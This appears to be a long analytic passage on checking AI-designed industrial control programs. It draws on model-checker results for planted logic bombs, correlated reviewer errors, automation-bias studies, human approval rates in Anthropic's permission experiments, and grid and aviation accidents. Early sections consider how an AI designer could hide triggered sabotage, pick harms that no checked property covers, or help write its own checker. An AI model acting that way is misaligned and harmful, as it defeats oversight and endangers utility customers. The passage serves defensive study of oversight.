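If an AI designer hid something harmful in a controller, ordinary tests would probably miss it, because the designer could make it activate only under rare conditions. A model checker does not depend on those conditions occurring during a test. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, measured how well a model checker finds malicious code that people had planted.

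On a public set of 30 malicious and 30 clean programs, the tool detected all the malicious ones, proved 29 of the clean ones safe, and reached no verdict on the other. On the first release of a set modelled on a water-treatment test plant, it detected 149 of 150 malicious programs and raised no false alarms on 150 clean ones. For a detected program, the counterexample also shows the conditions that trigger the harmful code. The researchers also wrote five versions of one malicious program, four of them disguised. The tool detected all five, while a simple search for suspicious patterns found only the undisguised one.

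Detection fell to 73 of 150 on a later release of the water-treatment set, in which some programs contain arithmetic that the solver could not work through in time. The 149 on the first release also depended on a setting that lets the tool approximate the parts of a program it cannot translate exactly. With the stricter setting, it found 75. The approximations can cause errors, and in the smaller set the looser setting wrongly flagged one clean program.

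Translation had caused an even worse failure in older tools. They left part of each program out of the model they checked, and the malicious code was in that part. The models of the clean and malicious programs were therefore practically identical, so checking any property would have given the same result for both. A user would have had no way of knowing that a "safe" verdict from such a tool was worthless.

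These results cover only code that stops the controller or breaks a stated property. Dantas and colleagues treat other malicious code as out of scope. This limit matters more for an AI designer than for the attackers in the experiments, because the AI may have read or written the properties and could choose a kind of harm that none of them covers. The experiments did not include an AI trying to defeat the checker, so the 100 per cent result on the first set does not show how well the method would work against one.

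The paper suggests another check for future work, comparing a suspect program with a trusted earlier version to find any difference in behaviour. This would suit revisions well. If engineers asked only for a new alarm limit, any other change would need an explanation, even if it broke no property. It would help less with a utility's first AI-written controller, which is supposed to behave differently from the old one.

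### A second model as checker

Since so much depends on reading the specification correctly, a utility might ask a second model to review the first one's work or to write its own version for comparison. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams of engineers each write a program from the same specification, and the system acts on the answer most of the programs give. Paying for every program several times held the idea back. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap programs from language models have started a new round of experiments.

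Using several versions of a program to guard against errors works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million inputs. Individually the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In a passage quoted on the blog of Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level for the problem they had set. The result showed that nobody can calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure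 rates, though extra versions may still be useful.

Compilers are a partial counterexample. Yang and colleagues knew about the 27-version experiment and watched for the same effect, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for one of their test programs. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs arise in the middle stages, where each compiler represents programs in its own way. The students' errors may have coincided because they were all struggling with the same hard parts of one problem. If so, two designers will make the same error if they misread the same sentence, but rarely if they understand the task and slip up in the details of their own designs.

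Language models seem to make many errors of the second kind. In Chen and colleagues' programming exercises, the wrong programs from five models were spread over about half as many tasks as they would have been if the models had failed independently. The exercises tested writing programs, not reviewing them, and models may be better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them. In Bayat and colleagues' experiment, a second agent caught some of the first agent's errors, but both agents were GPT-4o and the second sometimes accepted wrong code.

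An invented example shows how much shared errors limit review. Suppose an AI designer's programs contain 100 dangerous errors, and 40 of them come from sentences that most models misread. A second model catches 90 per cent of the other 60 errors but only 10 per cent of those 40, so 42 remain. A third model with the same abilities would reduce that to 33. A utility that judged the reviewers only on errors that don't come from misread sentences would expect them to catch 90 per cent of all errors, leaving ten after the first review and one after the second.

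Changing what reviewers read therefore helps more than adding reviewers. A second model given the specification for the dosing controller can confirm that the program holds the residual at 0.5. With the size of the contact tank, the flow records and the rule for disinfection, it might notice that the water stays in the tank for only 15 minutes at peak demand, but none of these experiments measured how likely that is. Unlike a second model, a proof tool does not process English, so it can repeat a misreading only if someone has written it into the properties.

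Even that difference is narrowing. Dantas and colleagues disclose that they used Anthropic's model Claude to write and review parts of the tool's code and test scripts, and to review their proofs before the human authors checked them. They say they reviewed and tested everything, and the comparison with PLCverif protects well against ordinary mistakes. But a utility that uses a model to design its controllers should find out whether the same model helped write the checker, especially if it worries about deliberate sabotage.

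Yang and colleagues tested several compilers against each other and did not need to know the right answer to a test, because a disagreement showed that something was wrong. This may also be the most practical way to use several models. A utility could have five models each write a dosing program, run all five in the same simulated water works, and have an engineer investigate every difference. Agreement between the programs would prove little, but a disagreement often points to an ambiguous sentence in the specification, which an engineer can rewrite before any of the 200 works has a program based on it.

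## Evidence on human approval

People still have to approve a design after tests, proofs and second models have checked it. Their approval makes a plant safer only if they reject dangerous designs at a higher rate than safe ones, and a signed approval form doesn't show whether they do. Suppose 1 per cent of an AI's designs are dangerous. Reviewers who reject 60 per cent of the dangerous designs and 10 per cent of the safe ones cut the dangerous share of what they approve to about 0.45 per cent. Reviewers who reject 30 per cent of each leave that share at 1 per cent, even though they reject more designs overall.

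Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which designs were dangerous. A utility rarely knows this until something goes wrong, but experimenters know in advance because they plant the errors themselves.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, a related problem called complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An engineer who approves control programs between repairs has to divide attention in this way.

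In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how much wrong advice affects experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when it was wrong (%) |
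|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap in accuracy comes from right suggestions improving the ratings.

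AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller University of Nottingham study that did include unaided reading. Ten readers judged mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. When the tool marked a harmless area, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of those cases, up from 21 per cent without AI. They seem to have dismissed false alarms fairly well but searched less carefully for cancers that the tool had not marked.

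Experts may resist false alarms particularly well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent. Very experienced readers still rated 63 per cent unremarkable. Each group made only 30 such readings with the AI, so the result is tentative.

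In control design, failing to notice what the AI left out is more dangerous than accepting something wrong that it included. If an AI submits a dosing program with a list of 20 hazards, an experienced engineer can easily cross out an implausible one, but the contact-time error would not be on the list.

### Rare faults and growing volume

A better AI designer makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because dangerous designs become rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people search images much less accurately when targets are rare. They found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

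The effect may be larger for very rare targets. Players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most such misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

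These people usually looked at pictures for only seconds, while someone reviewing a control program reads and reasons for hours. The effect might be weaker in design review, but it would be rash to assume it disappears.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of dangerous designs when these are rare, but even the largest possible increase would not cancel the benefit of a much better designer. On Wolfe and colleagues' figures, searchers miss 35 targets in 1,000 images when half the images contain one, but three when 1 per cent do. If reviewers now miss 40 per cent of dangerous designs, missing all of them would multiply the number that get through by 2.5. Even then, if an AI designer produced a tenth as many dangerous designs, only a quarter as many as now would reach the plant.

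This assumes that the number of designs stays the same, and AI makes designs cheap. Suppose a utility's reviewers see 500 changes to control programs a year. If 1 per cent are dangerous and the reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, two dangerous changes get through. If the utility uses AI to make 5,000 changes with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only 30 per cent, 35 get through. The figures are invented, but they show how much each factor matters:

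| Changes a year | Dangerous (%) | Caught in review (%) | Dangerous changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 30 | 35 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 30 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.35 |

Most of the rise from 2 to 35 comes from the larger number of changes, and the rest comes from weaker review. A designer that is ten times better does not quite offset both. If the utility kept to 500 changes a year, the same designer would reduce the risk almost sixfold, even with the weaker review.

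### A company that doubled its output

No utility has published figures like these for AI-written control programs, but a software company has let researchers measure something similar. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been added to a program's main code. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

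The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The company's total volume of changes roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. The share of changes that human reviewers looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews grew from 19 to 84 per cent.

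As the volume of code changes tripled, the number that received a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, though their share fell. The number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company seems to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more code.

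Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that review still worked, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The measures would also miss the contact-time error at the water works.

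The flat figures do not show that the lost human review was worthless, either. Automated review may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may have applied its "created by AI" label mainly to safer changes. A reviewer who leaves no comment may also have read a good change closely and had nothing to add. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to receive human review as the others. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging, so reviewers evidently read some of them with care.

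Records from open-source projects are similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI's code. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review.

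### What clicking "approve" is worth

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Neither figure shows how carefully users review the requests. If 99 per cent of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of all requests. A user who refused 3 per cent at random would approve 97 per cent, but would stop only 3 per cent of the dangerous commands on average.

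Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people would refuse a command known to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, itself an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands.

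Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to damage, and people may be more careful with a real water supply. Still, a moderate bias would not eliminate a gap this large.

The testers would have added little to the checker. They refused six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have been expected to refuse about 16 if the two had failed independently. Adding the testers would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A utility that counted the checker and the person as independent safeguards would therefore be making the mistake described in the reliability calculations.

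Approving a design is more like approving a plan than like answering these requests. When Claude presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may often do so because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous, so the figure does not measure how well they catch errors. It does suggest that people read a proposal more critically when they see all of it at once and expect to live with the result.

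### Therac-25 and the case against relying on people

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, is a classic case of operators approving a machine's actions out of habit. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, recounts in an opinion piece for Military Times that operators had to confirm the machine's actions, which was supposed to guarantee safety. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator could continue by following the instruction to "press P to proceed". Because the messages were frequent and rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. Six patients received overdoses and three died before investigators found that the software had several dangerous flaws.

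Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was not an AI system, but its designers finished the software before it treated anyone, as an AI designer would finish a dosing program. The operators could not correct the designers' mistakes and had no useful information on which to base a refusal. An engineer at the water works could end up in a similar position if a verification tool reported "unknown" for 50 properties of every new program and nearly all of them turned out to be harmless. After a few months, the engineer would probably approve new programs without investigating the unknown results.

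In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People who seldom do the work lose the skill to do it, but the occasions when they must step in are likely to be the hardest. Rivelli's argument contains the same contradiction, since it assumes that people are unreliable but relies on them to approve the machine's designs. Bainbridge's point about skill also applies to design review, because engineers who stop writing controllers will gradually get worse at judging them.

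In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight functions expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms. He proposed that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. It is fair to require the same of utilities, whatever human oversight the law demands, and the figures above suggest that many current arrangements would fail this test.

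Requiring human approval can also shift blame onto the approver. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the responsibility when it fails. If an engineer has ten minutes to approve a program that no person wrote, the main effect of the approval is to make the engineer the person to blame if the program fails.

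### What the extra time is worth

Much of this evidence comes from people who had to react quickly. In an experiment at Volvo Cars that the same column mentions, almost 30 per cent of people, with only moments to act, let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Someone reviewing a chlorine controller can take three weeks, test it in a simulated water works, break each sensor signal in turn and ask a colleague from another department. The reviewer also does not have to stay alert through thousands of uneventful hours. Both are advantages of mediated control over having a person supervise a model in the loop.

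But time helps only if reviewers use it to learn something new. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarizes earlier work in which forcing people to look for longer in difficult visual searches did not reduce their misses. A reviewer who spends three weeks checking a program against a wrong specification will only become more confident in a dangerous design. Review time is also easy to take away, even without abolishing human review. At the software company, the share of changes that no human reviewed tripled as volume grew and the company moved the work to automated reviewers.

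### Measures that might improve review

Planting faults has the most direct experimental support, though the results conflict. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 per cent of 250 displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and gave feedback after each, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Airport security in many countries already uses software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies screeners when a threat they detected was fake.

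In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked people to look for two different letters and planted one more often than the other. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. If this carries over to code, planting reversed signs in control programs would make engineers better at finding reversed signs but do little to help them find errors in contact time. The utility would also have to plant mistakes in the specification, which takes more imagination.

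Chen and Howe got a less favourable result. They had volunteers search simulated images to compare the usual practice in Australian breast screening, where two people read every image, with a scheme in which one person reads each image and the time saved is spent on images with planted targets. In the more realistic experiment, planting targets led volunteers to report more of the real targets but also more that were not there, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in their ability to tell whether a real target was present. Chen and Howe recommended against a clinical trial.

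That may be less discouraging for a water works than for a clinic. A false alarm in breast screening means a frightened patient and further tests, while a false alarm about a dosing program usually means that the old program runs for another month. Reviewers who become more suspicious of everything will still let fewer dangerous designs through. (The exception is an urgent correction to a fault that is already in service.)

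Planted faults can also measure how often reviewers catch errors, even if they don't make reviewers more alert. If a utility slips 30 faulty programs into a year's reviews and the reviewers catch 18, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 per cent, with a range of about 41 to 77 per cent. This estimate is crude and covers only the kinds of fault that were planted, but it is far more than most organisations know about their approvers, and it would provide some of the evidence Green demands. The utility must also make sure that an approved fake can never reach a PLC, just as Anthropic made sure that approving its fake commands ran nothing dangerous.

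Adding a second reviewer is more common, but the evidence for it is weaker. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive. Two engineers who read the same documents may share blind spots, as two models do.

An AI reviewer can help people handle a large volume of work but may draw their attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on automated code review, cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they did not save time. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52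 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, an automated checker missed 17 per cent.

Asking reviewers to write down what they expect before they see the design should counter automation bias more directly. In the Nottingham study, readers found far more of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without the AI. An engineer could work out how long water stays in the contact tank at peak flow, write down the residual this requires, and only then open the AI's program. None of these experiments tested that procedure on control engineers, so the case for it rests on analogy. One result with machine reviewers also supports it. Anthropic's checker is not shown the explanations that Claude gives for its actions, partly to prevent Claude from persuading it to make a bad decision. When the developers included Claude's messages and the outputs of its tools, the checker performed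 worse on their test of unauthorised actions. Reviewers will eventually need the comments that Rivelli wants the AI designer to write, but they should probably not read them first.

An independent hazard analysis extends this idea from one reviewer to a whole team. People who know the plant, but have not seen the AI's design or its list of hazards, list what could go wrong and what must never happen. The approver then compares the design with their list. The argument for this method is strong because few other measures could reveal a hazard missing from the specification. But the experiments here support it only indirectly, and the team will miss hazards too. A utility could test the method by having two teams analyse the same plant and counting how many known hazards each finds.

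Limits on volume also have only indirect support. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, and reviewers at the software company wrote about the same number of comments however many changes arrived. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For control programs, a simple limit could cap the number of changes each reviewer may approve in a month. Staff would then have an incentive to combine several changes into one, so the limit would also have to cover the amount of altered logic.

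Reviewers also have to stay competent. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills, and they learn how the automation can fail. A water utility could similarly have its engineers occasionally write a controller themselves, even when the AI could do it in minutes, and compare it with the AI's version before either goes into service.

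## Accident reports and experience in service

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators start from errors that nobody found in time. None of the accidents below involved an AI-designed controller, but they involved the kind of fixed, deterministic logic that mediated control relies on. They give some idea of which faults survive testing and approval.

### Where 34 control systems went wrong

In *Out of control* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed incidents in which control systems had failed. It asked at which stage of each system's life the main cause arose. A trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, lists the shares for all 34 incidents, which correspond to these numbers:

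| Stage at which the main cause arose | Incidents | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44 |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20 |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15 |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15 |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6 |

An AI designer that made no programming mistakes would have prevented the five design and implementation failures, and perhaps some of the seven that came from later changes. The 15 specification failures would have remained unless the AI had also improved the specification, for instance by asking what should happen when a sensor fails.

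The sample has only 34 incidents, and the analysis dates from the first edition in 1995. Even if the incidents were a random sample of control failures, the true share of specification errors could be anywhere from about 27 to 62 per cent. They were not, because HSE wanted case studies of obvious, preventable defects. HSE maintains that its findings still apply, but the incidents can't show how often today's networked controllers fail for each reason.

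Hindsight may also inflate the figure for failures attributed to specification. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always name a requirement that the specification should have stated, even if the programmer could reasonably have been expected to know it. The sample therefore supports only the claim that wrong or missing requirements are a common cause of control failures, and that many would still occur even with better programming.

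*Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, describes a failure of this kind at a water supply that was also used for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff made another supply available. When someone shut off the water by mistake, the closed pipe held its pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm detected low pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted it to detect when no water was available. The designers of the dosing controller similarly asked for a steady residual when they wanted disinfected water.

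### South Australia, 2016: a limit on voltage dips

On 28 September 2016, two tornadoes about 170 kilometres apart damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. A damaged line causes a short circuit, and the voltage dips for a fraction of a second until a breaker disconnects the line. The grid had six such dips in two minutes, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO).

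The wind turbines could ride through a single voltage dip, but protection settings at eight wind farms made them sharply reduce their output if the number of dips within two minutes exceeded a pre-set limit. A ninth farm also cut its output. Together, the nine farms shed 456 megawatts, about a quarter of the state's demand, in less than seven seconds.

The missing power began to flow in from the neighbouring state of Victoria through an interconnector. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, the flow grew so large that another automatic scheme disconnected the interconnector. South Australia was then on its own and about 1,000 megawatts short. Grids have automatic load shedding for this situation, which cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. But the frequency fell too fast for it to help, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

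Each piece of logic followed its settings. AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, said its farms had performed as designed and in line with the generator performance standards and their licences. The danger was missed during approval partly because the people responsible for the whole grid did not know about the limit on repeated dips. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) describes this limit as a previously unknown technical setting. AEMO concluded that correct technical information about connected equipment is critical. It also proposed changes to generators' licence conditions because it had found deficiencies in the performance standards themselves.

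Testing one farm more thoroughly might not have revealed the danger. An engineer who saw the turbines cut their power after several dips could reasonably have concluded that the protection worked. The nine farms lost about 50 megawatts each on average, which would have been manageable if only one farm had been affected. The danger came from many farms responding to the same storm within seconds. An equivalent test for the 200 water works would examine what happens to the region when every controller takes its "safe" action at once. A specification for a single controller would not normally include such a test.

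Once engineers had identified the problem, several wind farms soon changed their settings, and AEMO limited the output of the others until they had done the same. This supports the argument that fixed logic is easy to repair. However, AEMO said only that the changes had removed the risk of a recurrence "given the same number of disturbances", so a longer series of dips could still exceed a limit.

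Similar faults had occurred before. The South Australian Hansard (2017) records the state's Treasurer quoting a speech by AEMO's Dr Marxsen, who recalled disruptive events in 2003 and 2004 that involved coal and gas generators, and a near miss with gas generators on 3 March. Marxsen said that in each case the generators' complex software control systems had failed to ride through voltage disturbances. Correcting a setting permanently removes one systematic fault, but engineers elsewhere can build the same misunderstanding into different equipment.

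### Spain and Portugal, 2025: rules about voltage

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. In a statement on the report, ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including a rule that made the output of wind and solar farms push the voltage in the wrong direction.

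The rule concerns reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work but strongly affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. According to REE, the Spanish grid operator, conventional power stations had to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, whatever their output. Renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, keeping reactive power in a constant ratio to output.

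Suppose a solar farm's controller keeps reactive power at a fixed ratio to output, so that the farm absorbs 20 units of reactive power when it produces 100 megawatts. If output falls to 50 megawatts, the farm absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. If the voltage was already too high, the farm should absorb more, but its controller does not take voltage into account. A program that kept the ratio perfectly would pass every test against that rule and still push the voltage higher.

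Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs the sequence of events from the final report. Shortly after noon, power on the European grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage climbed further.

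At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 megawatts in several regions within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:24, Spain had lost its last connection to France.

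Automatic load shedding then worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had built it for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, whereas this cascade began with too much voltage. The panel found that the defence plans met their requirements but were not equipped for a fast cascade of this kind. A load-shedding program that an AI designed flawlessly from the same requirements would also have failed that day.

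The danger was not caught during approval, partly because Spanish rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. The margin between normal operation and disconnection could therefore be zero. Each limit may have looked reasonable on its own. Digital Substation reports that security calculations that morning indicated the grid could survive the loss of any single component. This standard test did not cover a chain of disconnections in which each one made the next more likely.

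There had also been warnings. The Electric Power Research Institute described persistent problems on the Spanish grid, where voltage had repeatedly exceeded its limits and protection equipment had often disconnected plants. In his slides on the blackout, Bialek (2026) stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. He counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, on a day when wind and solar supplied around 70 per cent of Spain's generation. Industry associations complained in a statement carried by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law had not allowed renewables to help control voltage.

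The Iberian case is less clear-cut than the South Australian one because some equipment did not follow the rules. Several conventional generators fell short of the reactive power required of them, for which the rules imposed no financial penalty. Some plants disconnected at voltages below the legal limits, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. In several cases, engineers seem to have left the manufacturer's default settings in place instead of using the full range in the grid code. A widely used AI designer could become a similar source of defaults, giving unrelated plants the same plausible setting.

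The blackout is also an argument for more deterministic automation. Spain's grid had large coils, called shunt reactors, that absorb reactive power, but operators connected them by hand. According to the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and voltage control at generators. Every plant needs its own tuning, so an AI designer could make that work cheaper. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so a better specification would have been very valuable.

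Recovery depended partly on power from France and Morocco. After failing to restart several Spanish regions on their own, engineers re-energised them from adjoining regions. Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16. If the same fault had also blacked out France, the outage would probably have lasted much longer.

### The 737 MAX: a warning that came too late

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the flight-control software of its 737 MAX airliner to make the aircraft handle like earlier models. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, with the flaps up and the pilots flying by hand, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

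MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. That sensor read far too high on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its rule required, until the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing had increased the maximum angle MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees. Some officials who had assessed the earlier version did not know about the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds and counter it with a known procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore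 did not face the additional alarms that confused the crews.

An AI-written controller could pass approval in the same way. Suppose reviewers approve a dosing program that can change the feed by at most 5 per cent, and a later revision raises the limit to 20 per cent. The change seems small if they look only at the altered line, but it invalidates their earlier judgement that an operator would have plenty of time to react. The seven failures after commissioning that HSE recorded suggest that later changes were already a problem when people made all of them.

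Every 737 MAX had the flaw, but it took a faulty sensor to trigger it, so the aircraft did not all fail together and the first crash served as a warning. Boeing told airlines how to respond to the malfunction and began work on a correction, but the aircraft kept flying, and the second crash came less than five months later. Regulators then grounded the fleet worldwide. After a first failure, a utility whose 200 works share a controller would also have to choose between keeping it in use during the repair and taking it out of service. The utility could not stop supplying water, so taking the controller out of service would require an older program to go back to or enough staff to run the pumps by hand.

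### One file and 8.5 million computers

A trigger shared by many systems can remove even that warning. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, including machines at airlines and hospitals.

CrowdStrike's own analysis found that its software supplied 20 input values, but the new file required it to compare a twenty-first. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Earlier files had passed their tests because they accepted anything in the twenty-first place, so the software never had to read it. An automatic checker approved the new file because it was also written to expect 21 values, and so, as with the gripper program, the check contained the same error it was supposed to find.

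CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The company had not released this type of file in stages, and it introduced staged releases afterwards.

Someone may have to turn a key and load each new program onto an industrial controller, which slows this kind of spread. If the utility updated one works a day, a fault that appeared within a week would reach about seven of the 200. This delay is worth keeping even if an AI can write a new program in minutes. But a staged release reveals only faults that are triggered during the release. A program that fails in the first cold week of winter could be installed at all 200 works in spring and summer without setting off an alarm.

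### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's data centres are the best-known case of AI moving from advice to direct control. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that neural networks trained on past sensor data had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. The system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them.

Two years later, DeepMind and Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the data centre the best action that met a set of safety constraints. The local control system checked the command again before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. Google reported average energy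 savings of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when the system started.

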